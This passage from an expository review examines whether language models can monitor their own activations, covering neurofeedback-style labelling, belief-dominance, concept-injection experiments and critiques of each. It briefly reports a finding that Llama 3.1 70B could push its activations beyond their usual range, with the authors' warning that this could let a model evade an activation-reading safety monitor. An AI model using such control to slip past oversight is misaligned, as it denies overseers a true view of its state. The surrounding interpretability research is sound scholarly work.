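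*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped other models predict what the original model would do. A model's own explanations helped more than those from outside models that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Some models might have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, also had the advantage.

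A model could explain its choices more usefully than an outsider could, without observing its own reasoning. Suppose it prefers a hotel because it believes families care most about a low price. If it gives that belief as its explanation, it has stated what drove the choice and what will drive its next choice of hotel. An outsider may guess a different belief, such as that families care most about location. The model needs only its beliefs about families and hotels to give this explanation, and the explanation is informative because the same beliefs drive its behaviour.

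## Language models that classify their own activations

Most of the experiments so far asked models about their answers, such as whether an answer would be right or why a model chose it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about their activations instead. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For example, a person might see their brain's response to frightening pictures as a fear score on a screen and try to lower it. A language model receives its score as text in the prompt.

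### Labels computed from activations

The researchers used first-person sentences about acceptable or wrong acts, from a dataset called ETHICS. They gave each sentence a label in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the sentence and averaged its activations at one layer over all the tokens. This gives a list of thousands of numbers.
2. They chose a direction, which is another list of the same length. They multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products. The total measures how far the sentence lies along the direction.
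3. They gave the label 1 to sentences whose total was above the median and 0 to the rest.

The model then saw a prompt containing many labeled sentences, followed by a new sentence to label. The prompt described the label as "the score of the activation of your brain", and the model had to infer the rule from the examples.

For the first kind of direction, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict from the activations whether people had judged the act acceptable or wrong, and used the direction that best separated the two. The second kind came from principal component analysis, which ignores the human judgments. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Most of these components were largely unrelated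 to the probe's direction.

Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately when it was given more examples. Its accuracy was highest for the probe's direction, lower for the early principal components, and lowest for the late ones. It always fell well short of a classifier with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space".

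They also tested whether models could shift their activations on request. After the examples, they told the model to imitate one of the two labels. In explicit control, the model wrote its own sentence. In implicit control, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed that sentence. They compared the sentences' totals under the two instructions. They swapped the labels between groups of sentences so that a model that merely reacted to the digits 0 and 1 would show no effect.

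Models could do both, but implicit control was much weaker and almost absent in early layers. Larger models generally had more control. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could push its activations along the probe's direction beyond their usual range. Li and colleagues warn that a model with this ability could evade a safety monitor that reads its activations.

Li and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that the method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. In their October 2025 revision, they add that they did not set out to prove or disprove metacognition in the full philosophical sense. But they also maintain that the method separates second-order processes from first-order ones, because the labels come from the model's own activations, whereas the human verdicts are external to it.

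### One ethics sentence, worked through

The dataset includes the sentence "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". In an invented example, a model has only three activations and the probe direction is (0.1, 1, 0).

| Sentence | Average activations | Total along the direction | Label if the median is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" | (0.2, −0.9, 0.4) | 0.02 − 0.90 + 0 = −0.88 | 0 |
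| "hated" | (0.3, 1.1, 0.4) | 0.03 + 1.10 + 0 = 1.13 | 1 |

A person reading the prompt sees none of these numbers, but they can see that the examples about theft and cruelty are mostly labeled 1 and the examples about kindness mostly 0, so they label the "hated" sentence 1. The model could do the same. Although the label comes from the model's activations, those activations depend on the sentence, and the researchers chose a direction that separates acts much as human readers do.

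Overall accuracy therefore does little to show whether a model reads its activations or judges each act as people do. Suppose the labels agree with the human verdicts on 85 of 100 sentences. A model that judged as people do would score 85%, and a model that read its activations perfectly would score 100%. A model that scored 80% could be doing either one imperfectly. The two strategies differ only on the other 15 sentences, where judging as people do would get every label wrong.

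Even success on those 15 sentences would not establish a second-order representation. As with the mixed film review in the first section, the model could be judging only the acts, even if its own leanings differ from the human verdicts and show up in its activations.

### Taking the meaning out of the labels

Singh and colleagues shuffled the human verdicts among the sentences before training the probe, so a sentence about hitting someone might be labeled acceptable. The probe still yields a direction, and the activations still determine every label, but the labels no longer reflect whether the acts are moral.

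Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label, and so did Llama 3.1 70B's. One weakness of these tests was that the probe had fewer training sentences than activations, so it could easily fit even random labels. The researchers repeated the test with enough sentences, using a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts very long prompts, and that model's accuracy also fell sharply.

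A model that could report its activations along any direction would have kept its accuracy, so the result rules out an ability that general. It is weaker evidence against a more limited ability, because a direction from shuffled labels may not correspond to anything the model uses. Such a direction may also capture little of the variation between sentences, and Li and colleagues had already found that this makes a direction hard to report. Similarly, people can often tell that they are hungry, though they cannot report the average firing rate of a thousand random neurons.

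Principal components involve no human judgments to shuffle, so Singh and colleagues used a different control. They trained probes on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, which contains no information about word order. Given the same number of examples as the model, between 100 and 400, these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The "metacognitive space" may therefore consist of directions whose labels a model can guess from the text. The first few components capture the largest differences between sentences, some of which could be as simple as length. A model that guessed from the text would do best on directions that match visible properties, such as morality, and worst on directions that match no property a reader could name. Li and colleagues found this pattern. Such a model would also do worse than a classifier with full access to the activations.

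The same cues could explain explicit control. A model that has learned that label 1 goes with cruelty can write a cruel sentence, and its activations will then match the label. Singh and colleagues therefore say that the control results may show only that models can control what they write.

That does not cover implicit control, where the model writes nothing. But activations depend on all the text so far, so an instruction to imitate cruel sentences could change how the model processes an innocent one that follows, just as a warning about a character can make a reader suspicious of his kindness. We would expect this weak effect even if the model monitored nothing.

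A result in the first version of the paper also fits this explanation. Li and colleagues found that prompts targeting an early principal component usually shifted it less than prompts targeting other directions did. If the model had located the component among its activations and was adjusting it, the prompts aimed at it should have shifted it most.

The October 2025 revision came before this critique but addresses a related worry. It repeats the experiments on true and false statements, on happy and sad material, and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. These properties are also visible in the text, so the new datasets have the same problem. The revision also argues that when labels come from outside the model, researchers cannot be sure which internal states correspond to them. Labels taken from the model's own activations avoid that uncertainty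 for researchers, but the model receives only sentences and digits in either case.

### Predicting whether knowledge or the prompt will win

A better test would use a property that readers cannot easily see in the text. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to find one in conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt claims. They were testing for one of the possible indicators of consciousness in a 2023 list, which requires a system to act on its beliefs and update them by monitoring itself. They stress that meeting this requirement would not prove that a model is conscious.

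In a typical prompt, an anonymous Reddit post claims that Toko Yasuda plays the piano, and the model must say which instrument she plays. The true answer is the guitar. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers record its activations along the way. They then insert each recorded activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions the guitar, that activation scores 1 for the guitar, and otherwise 0. The average score is the answer's belief dominance:

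BD = activations that yield the answer / activations tested

Suppose the model writes 60 tokens and the researchers test 15 layers, which makes 900 activations. If 360 of them yield "guitar" and 90 yield "piano", the scores are 0.40 and 0.10.

These scores reflect something that affects the model's answers. Attributing a false claim to an encyclopedia rather than to Reddit raised the claim's dominance relative to the true answer. Strengthening the losing answer in the activations moved the balance between the two answers the intended way in 67% to 85% of cases.

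To test monitoring, they sorted the scores into low, middle and high, and gave the model 30 labelled questions, ten from each class. The model then had to label new questions without answering them. The test used 300 questions, each presented once with a bare false claim, once with a claim from a reliable source and once with a claim from an unreliable one, making 900 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did better than the one in three expected from random guessing. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored between 0.39 and 0.43, but Llama's scores of 0.34 and 0.35 were not significantly above chance.

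Singh and colleagues obtained the 900 prompts and trained probes on the input embeddings of only the subject (Toko Yasuda) and the claimed answer (piano). The probes had no access to the source of the claim, the question or the true answer. The table shows the accuracy of the models and the probes on the factual questions, first on the original mix of classes and then on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

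| Score to predict | Model | Probe on two names | Model, equal classes | Probe, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama, claimed answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, claimed answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, but the probes were never worse. Making the classes equal in size mattered most for Llama's best result, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.39. When one class is more common than the others, a model can score above one in three just by favouring it.

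Singh and colleagues suggest that the names work as cues because they indicate how often the subject and the answer appear in text. If so, fame, the public cue that helps to predict which trivia questions a model can answer, would also help to predict whether the model resists a false claim.

### How much the name probes establish

The table shows that the names contain at least as much information about the labels as the models displayed. It does not show whether the probes or the models learn better, because the probes learned from 450 prompts and the models from 30. The models might still have used something other than the names. Singh and colleagues say that privileged access is not needed to explain the results of these experiments, but that their finding does not show that every version of the method must fail.

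The control may also be flawed. The three versions of a question share the same two names, and Singh and colleagues describe splitting the 900 prompts at random into training and test halves. Unless they kept the versions of each question together, about three quarters of the test prompts would share both names with a training prompt. The probes could then have partly memorised which names went with which labels, which would inflate their accuracy. Splitting the data by question would settle this. Even if the control proved weaker, the original claim would still lack support, because the original experiment did not measure how well the names alone predict the labels.

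A more basic limitation is that the model did not reason its way to an answer in the labelling test. It read the question and produced a single digit, whereas the researchers had computed belief dominance from activations that arose during that reasoning. At best, the model was forecasting how the reasoning would go, as in the experiments where models predict whether they know an answer. Even a good forecast would not show that the model was monitoring a state it was in.

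To test whether models were matching patterns in the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected an activation that encoded the claimed answer while the model read a question, and left the text unchanged. They reasoned that the model's labels should stay the same if it relied on the text. Instead, Gemma labelled the claimed answer's dominance "high" on 47% of the factual questions, up from 17%. For the true answer, the share of "high" labels fell from 35% to 23%. Llama's labels also shifted on the factual questions, but not on the pronouns.

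The reasoning fails because a model also uses its activations to match patterns in the text. Singh and colleagues point out that if the model computes its label from the two names, strengthening "piano" in its activations will change the label. A better intervention would strengthen the model's tendency to trust the user, which should favor the claimed answer without adding anything about pianos. If the labels changed accordingly, the model would be responding to more than the prominence of a name.

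Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how a model would carry out the monitoring. Two of them, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and Mor Geva, gave Singh and colleagues their data and answered questions about it. Singh and colleagues credit them with helping to refine the critique's main claims.

The same data would allow a stricter test, in which researchers check whether a model correctly ranks the three versions of a single question. The versions share their names, so a predictor that uses only names must give all three the same label. Researchers could compare the model's ranking with that of an outsider who knows both the names and the source of the claim. If the model did better, it would have privileged access relative to that outsider, but its ranking could still rest on a first-order judgment, such as how much to trust a Reddit post about Toko Yasuda.

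## Language models that report a concept injected into their activations

In the last section's experiments, the text determined the activations, so a reader could often guess the labels. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. He altered the activations of Claude models directly, without changing the text, and asked the models whether they noticed.

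### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method has four steps, here with bread as the concept:

1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply.
2. He did the same with many other words and averaged the results.
3. He subtracted the average from the activations for bread. This leaves a concept vector, a list of numbers for whatever is particular to bread.
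4. In a new conversation, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the same layer, from just before his question until the end of the reply.

With only three activations, the values for bread might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the average values (0.4, 0.3, 0.5). The concept vector is the difference, (0.5, −0.1, 0), and at strength 2 the experimenter would add (1.0, −0.2, 0) to the activations at every token.

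In the new conversation, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Another Claude model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, and only then name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, at the best strength and at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Some of the other seven models also succeeded, at lower rates. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. (Lindsey ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they cover none of the later Claude models.)

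The model mostly failed to report weak injections. After strong ones, it could become incoherent and talk as though the concept were in front of it. Once, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

### What the design secures

The text is the same whether or not there is an injection, so an observer who has only the text can only guess. Guessing cannot explain the results, because a model that said yes at random on 10% of trials would have less than one chance in 30,000 of completing 100 control trials without a false alarm. The reports therefore depend on something in the activations that can't be inferred from the text, and this is privileged access by design, as Singh and colleagues accept.

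The injection continues while the model writes, so the model could still infer it from its own words, as an outsider could. A model injected with "amphitheaters" may start writing about amphitheaters, notice that this is odd, and conclude that someone has tampered with it. Claude did almost exactly that in one trial, when it denied any injection, used the word by accident, and then reversed its answer. Lindsey therefore counted only replies in which the detection came before the word.

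Lindsey also considered two other ways an injection could lead the model to say yes without detecting it. The injection might make the model more likely to agree with anything, but injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, to which the answer was no, did not produce more yeses. It might also make the model more inclined to talk about the injected concept, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

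Lindsey did not claim to have shown a second-order representation directly. To illustrate a report without one, he describes asking a model what it is thinking about while an experimenter stimulates the neurons behind the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about" because such answers begin that way, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". A yes-or-no question about injected thoughts is harder to answer in this way, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself lead the model to say "yes". Lindsey argues that for the injection to lead to a "yes", the model must first have registered something about its own state, even if only that a thought was unusual in the context.

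### Unusual states and altered ones

Singh and colleagues question that last step. Suppose a model is reading a researcher's message about neural networks while the concept of bread is strongly active in its layers. Bread doesn't fit the conversation. Language models learn in pretraining how well words fit their context, and a model could use this ability to say yes whenever something doesn't fit. The state that leads it to say yes could then be about the conversation, much as "this sentence is odd" is about a sentence.

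Lindsey's control and injection trials can't separate this rival from a report about tampering, because both statements are false on every control trial and true on every injection trial. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They left the model's activations unchanged but began the prompt with sentences telling it, for example, that it was obsessed with Zurich and that everything it wanted to say related to Zurich.

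| Trial | "Someone altered my activations" | "Something here is unusual" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | False | False |
| Injection | True | True |
| Gaslight | False | True |

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject a concept into a Claude model's activations, so the experiments used open-weight models. In the two-way test, the model could report an injection or report none. For three of the models, the table gives the share of trials on which the model reported an injection.

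| Model | Control | Injection | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma is the clearest case. Like Claude, it never falsely reported an injection on an ordinary control trial, yet it reported one over four times as often when a prompt told it to be obsessed as it did after a real concept injection. Qwen2.5 nearly always reported nothing, so its results are weak evidence either way. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, and Qwen3-32B reproduced it with one of two prompt wordings.

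In the three-way test, the prompt told the model about both kinds of manipulation and asked which had happened, if either. Every model that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern failed to tell the two apart reliably. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers with one of the wordings:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
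| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The injections clearly affected the model, which answered "nothing" far less often. But when it reported a manipulation on an injection trial, it identified the right kind only about 52% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B performed close to chance. Gemma also failed, and Qwen2.5 again answered "nothing" on nearly every trial.

### How much the third condition can show

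These results are good evidence that the open models don't recognise injections as such, but weaker evidence about self-monitoring. The bottom row of the last table shows one reason. Anyone can identify a gaslight trial without introspection, by reading the prompt. Even when the prompt contained a page of instructions to talk about a concept such as Zurich, Llama 3.1 70B answered "prompt manipulation" only 27.7% of the time, barely more often than on control trials. It may have been confused by the task, and if so, its answers about its activations don't tell us much about what it could detect.

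The layer at which the vector is injected matters too. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which each model did best. The best layer was never later than the eighth, and for most settings it was the second. Activations that early are still close to the input embeddings, so adding a bread vector there may be much like adding the word "bread" to the prompt, and a model might well struggle to tell the two apart. Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through the network, where the comparison might give a different result.

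Singh and colleagues concede that the test also has a conceptual problem, since a real monitor of internal states might not know where a state came from. A person can be aware that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or it simply came to her. Identifying the source of a state therefore takes more than second-order representation. They say passing the test would not establish second-order representation either, because a detector for some telltale side effect of injections could pass it without representing anything as a state of the model.

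The statement "my current state is unusual" is second-order. The first-order account requires only a statement like "this conversation is unusual", and both statements are true in the gaslight condition. The condition therefore tests whether a model can identify the cause of an odd state, but it doesn't show whether the model's reports are about itself.

Two of Lindsey's other experiments test whether models confuse text with injected thoughts. In one, he injected a concept such as bread while Claude read an unrelated sentence, then asked it to report the word it was thinking about and repeat the sentence. All the Claude models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. They could report the concept without mixing it into the text. Unlike the three-way test, though, the question already tells the model that there is a thought to report. The model could copy the sentence and name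 the most active concept through separate processes, neither of which needs to classify anything as internal.

In the other experiment, Lindsey wrote Claude's reply for it, using an out-of-place word such as "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, Claude said it was an accident. But if he also injected the bread vector into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Lindsey reads this as Claude checking the word against its earlier intentions. The irregularity account can also explain the result, because the injection makes bread part of the conversation's apparent topic, so the word no longer looks out of place.

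### Detecting without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two much larger open models and with 821 concepts instead of 50. The table shows their results beside Lindsey's. The ranges for their results run from the worst layer to the best, and they did not count incoherent replies.

| Model | Reported a thought | Also named the concept | False alarms |
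|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection but misidentified the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, so the model registers that something is off but not what it is. It then guesses, usually naming something common, concrete and pleasant. When it names the right concept, it does so because the injected vector eventually makes it output the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

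They argue that if the mechanism were sensitive to content, wrong guesses should at least be related to the injected concept. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they told the model that marked the replies to be very lenient and to count anything close in meaning as correct. The wrong guesses therefore exclude near misses.

The other experiments are better evidence, because they change one ability and leave the other mostly alone:

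- They replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept word, for example "Bread." This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that Qwen wrote its reply undisturbed. It detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in the middle and late layers it mentioned the concept much less.
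- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 at layer 35.

The "Bread." experiment is also evidence against the irregularity account, although Lederman and Mahowald did not design it to test that. A reply of "Bread." to a message about neural networks is an irregularity in plain text, yet neither model ever mistook it for an injected thought when there was no injection. This doesn't directly contradict what Singh and colleagues found, because one stray word is less odd than a page of instructions to obsess about Zurich, and they tested smaller models. But a model that said yes to anything out of place should have said yes here at least occasionally.

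If a model detects an injected concept without identifying it, that doesn't show whether the model is representing its own state. When the concept is bread, for example, the model could represent "something is wrong with me" or "something is wrong here", neither of which mentions bread. The first would be a second-order representation of the vague kind that Carruthers and Williams allow for.

### Asking about another model, or a cow

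A better test of whether the model is detecting something about itself is to inject a concept into it and ask it about something else. Lederman and Mahowald showed their models a transcript of the experiment with another AI model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. The models had no evidence about whether this had happened, but for injections at many layers they said yes as often as they did when asked about themselves.

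They then focused on the early layers, where the first-person rate was clearly higher, and asked Qwen other questions with the same framing of a researcher and a 50% chance. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. These rates were all lower than the rate at which Qwen reported thoughts injected into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of that effect is genuine. But a sizeable part of it seems to be a tendency, caused by the injection, to agree that whatever strange thing the prompt describes is happening. Lindsey's control questions would have missed this because they were unrelated to the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald also found little bias when they asked similar plain questions.

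An earlier version of the paper took the gap between the first-person and third-person rates in early layers as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. The current version withdraws that interpretation and explains why in an appendix. The third-person prompt was much longer than the original, and equally long prompts that asked the model about itself lowered the rates in the same way. With a short prompt that asked Qwen about a separate character named "Chat", the third-person rate rose considerably, though it often stayed below the first-person rate. That remaining gap is the best evidence in these experiments for something specific to the self, but it depends heavily on how the question is worded.

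### What post-training contributes

Post-training affects the results in two ways. Lindsey found that Claude base models fairly often claimed to detect an injected thought whether or not there was one, and did no better than chance overall. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, found that the model detected injected concepts best when it spoke as the assistant that post-training had created, and concludes that post-training largely elicits the ability. But post-training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states, as the effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction suggested.

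The formula for d′ suggests what that removal changed. With Gemma's rates of detection and false alarms afterwards, it gives

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8

A model with the same d′ that reported only 10.8% of injections, as Gemma did at first, would raise a false alarm on about one in 1,000 controls, and Gemma had raised none. Both sets of figures therefore fit a signal of constant quality, with a much higher threshold for saying yes before the removal than after it.

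A mediocre signal combined with a strong bias towards answering "no" would also produce no false alarms, so their absence need not mean that the model monitors itself precisely. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of such a bias in their own models. Even on trials where the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as on control trials, and late layers then suppressed this preference. When they asked ordinary questions during an injection, the balance between "yes" and "no" moved towards "no" instead.

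A first-order explanation can also appeal to the model's trained habit of denial. If an injection disturbs the model enough to weaken that habit, the model will say yes on injection trials and hardly ever otherwise. This explanation fits the results for the cow and hands questions, but it needs a further assumption to explain why they differ from the results for the thought question.

### Training a model to detect injections

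Rivera and Africa (2026), in *Steering Awareness*, trained a model to detect concepts injected into its activations. Singh and colleagues report that the model detected 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms. This result leaves little doubt that the activations contain information about the injection and that a model can learn to put it into words.

It is less clear what this shows about models without the training. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because fine-tuning may add a mechanism for the task that the model lacked. A probe trained on the same activations might detect injections just as well, and nobody would say that the probe introspects. Fine-tuning might do roughly the same thing as connecting such a probe to the model's vocabulary, and that connection doesn't obviously turn detection into introspection.

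However, monkeys and dolphins also needed a great deal of training before they declined any trials, and few people count that as evidence against metacognition in them. The trained model may likewise have learned to use a signal like Hampton's light on a panel, but an internal one that comes on when someone tampers with the model. The model learns from training what to say when the signal is on, and its answer could mean "I have been altered" or only "say yes now".

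Researchers could narrow this down with transfer tests, which would try the trained model on gaslight prompts, questions about another model's transcript, and kinds of tampering that were not in its training, such as deleting activations. If it still answered yes when asked about the other model, it would have learned to respond to the disturbance without learning which model was disturbed.

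## What would show a second-order representation

A model that reliably reports tampering with its activations may represent the fact that someone has altered it, or it may only contain a detector that triggers a fixed sentence. Singh and colleagues describe a very simple detector of this kind, based on the norm of the activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). If injecting a concept usually raises the norm, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold would catch most injections.

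The rule would even have privileged access, since its output depends on a number that nobody could work out from the text alone. But the rule doesn't depend on what the sentence means. If a programmer replaced the sentence with "tea is ready", the rule would work the same way.

More detailed reports have the same problem. Several groups have trained models to describe what their activations contain, and have found that a model explains its own internals better than another model can. Singh and colleagues reply that the architecture makes this inevitable, because a model already computes in its own format and another model would first have to learn to translate it.

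William Ramsey calls the general version of this worry the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what this explains that calling it a reliable cause does not. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat is made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room warms and eventually breaks a circuit, which turns off the heating. The strip's shape varies with the temperature, but the bending explains everything the thermostat does. Calling the strip a representation would explain more if the system used its shape as a stand-in for the temperature. For example, a controller might compare the strip's shape now with its shape at midnight to work out when to start heating the house for breakfast.

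Singh and colleagues don't try to settle what representation is, because philosophers disagree about it. Some tie a state's content to the information it carries, others to its function, to a match in structure, or to how the rest of the system uses it. Singh and colleagues instead adopt the modest rule that if a self-report could come from a detector no different from those behind a model's ordinary behaviour, there is no reason to credit the model with introspection. They admit that this gives no direct test for a second-order representation.

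### Three kinds of evidence

They do name three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case, though none would be conclusive.

One sign of a second-order representation is that it generalises as its proposed content predicts. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many sorts of abnormality, such as an injected concept, deleted activations or added noise. A state that represents something about one layer may properly respond to much less. Researchers therefore need to commit to the content before they run the test. Otherwise they could redescribe any detector to fit its results, for example by calling one that responds only to injections at layer 20 a perfect representation of disturbances at layer 20.

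Another sign would be that later processes use the state as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer or to control what the model does next. Suppose researchers inject a concept while a model is working through the second half of a quiz. If the model has registered that something disturbed it, it might hedge only the answers from that half. A detector that only triggers a set sentence would affect only what the model replies when someone asks about injections.

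Hedging could also have a first-order cause, because the injection might weaken the model's beliefs about the questions. Researchers could check by disabling the detector while leaving the injection in place. If the hedging stopped but the answers stayed just as bad, the hedging would have depended on the detector. Even if the model uses a signal, that signal may not be second-order. Kumaran and colleagues found one in Gemma, at the line break after an answer, that affects the model's ratings but could be about how well the answer fits the question.

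The remaining kind of evidence comes from separating what a state supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it. If someone claims that a norm detector represents interventions, researchers should test the detector on high norms without an intervention and on interventions without a high norm.

### Crossing the norm with the injection

An experiment that compares only untouched trials with strong injections can't separate detecting an injection from detecting a high norm, because the norm is high exactly when there is an injection. A fuller design varies the two independently, which gives four cells. The two additional cells, a high norm without an injection and an injection without a high norm, take some care to build.

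To get a high norm without an injection, researchers would have to search ordinary text for passages where the norm happens to be high, because scaling up the activations would itself be an intervention. To get an injection without a high norm, they could add the concept vector and then shrink the result to the activations' original length. For example, if the activations are (3, 4, 0), with a norm of 5, and the vector is (0, 4, 0), the sum is (3, 8, 0), with a norm of about 8.5. Multiplying every entry by 5/8.5 gives roughly (1.8, 4.7, 0), which again has a norm of 5 but points in a different direction from the original activations.

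The table shows whether the model should report an injection under each of three accounts. The third is the first-order account from the previous section, under which the model detects only that something in the conversation doesn't fit.

| Trial | Norm detector | Represents "I was altered" | Represents "this conversation is odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary norm, no injection | No | No | No |
| High norm, no injection | Yes | No | Only if the text is odd |
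| Ordinary norm, injection | No | Yes | If the concept is out of place |
| High norm, injection | Yes | Yes | If the concept is out of place |

The two middle rows separate the norm detector from the representation of being altered. To separate the last two columns as well, researchers could inject concepts that suit the text, such as the concept of bread during a conversation about bakeries. Nothing in the conversation would then be odd, but the researchers would still have altered the model.

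Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose that, without an injection, the model reports one on 2% of trials at an ordinary norm and 50% at a high norm, and that with an injection these rates are 10% and 60%. Raising the norm then adds 49 points on average (48 without an injection and 50 with one), and injecting a concept adds 9 (8 at an ordinary norm and 10 at a high one). Most of the model's apparent self-knowledge would be sensitivity to the norm, and the other 9 points would need a separate explanation.

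If the model reported an injection on every injection trial and no others, the norm could not be its cue, but it would still be using some other cue, perhaps a mismatch between the injected layer and the layer before it. Researchers could vary that cue independently of injection too, then do the same for any others they thought of. Each test would make a simple detector less plausible, but the tests could never rule out every possible cue.

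A failure in the second row would also be ambiguous. People judge their memories partly by how easily something comes to mind, and the judgment is about their memories even when it is wrong. Similarly, a model might use the norm as evidence that someone had altered it. If ordinary text happened to produce a high norm, this model would give the same reply as a mere norm detector, but it would have a false belief about itself, whereas the norm detector would have correctly detected a high norm.

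The model's later behavior could distinguish the two explanations. If it started rechecking its recent answers as though someone had tampered with them, "it wrongly took itself to have been altered" would explain the rechecking better than "it detected a high norm". The separation test therefore depends on evidence of how the model uses the internal state, which is why Ramsey's demand matters here.

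### How much to demand

Researchers also disagree about which systems should pass a strict enough test. Carruthers's standard is demanding, since he usually defines metacognition as representing one's own cognitive processes as such. Carruthers and Williams allow the representation to be less clear, and Proust does not require one.

Michael Anderson and Don Perlis, who build reasoning programs, defend a definition of metacognition that does not require representation. On their definition, a component X monitors and controls a component Y if information about Y's state flows to X and X sends control signals back to Y. The relationship is metacognitive if Y is a cognitive component. The printing rule would not qualify, because it monitors the activations but controls nothing. It would qualify if a programmer added a line that made the model redo its answer after an alarm. Attention also seems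 to qualify, although Carruthers and Williams offer it as an obvious case of control without metacognition.

Some of their programs also meet Carruthers's stricter standard. These programs store sentences and draw conclusions from them. If a program finds that it has stored both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open", it adds a sentence recording that its store contained this contradiction at that moment. It can then stop using the two sentences in its reasoning.

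This is about as clear a second-order representation as a machine could have. The new sentence is false if the program never stored both sentences, whatever the shop's hours are, whereas the truth of a state with the content "the shop's hours are unclear" would depend on the shop. Other cases can be tested in the same way, by asking what would make the state false. The new sentence also does well on Singh and colleagues' three kinds of evidence. The program can record a contradiction on any subject, its later reasoning uses the record, and the cue is hardly separate from the content, because finding the two sentences is finding the contradiction. Other programs by Anderson and Perlis monitor and control themselves without any such sentences. Anderson and Perlis maintain that those programs still represent their own processes, because on their view a representation is anything a system uses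 to guide its actions towards some target.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that second-order representation can be far simpler than this. His example is a signal that researchers have found in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. It reflects the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

error = reward received − reward expected

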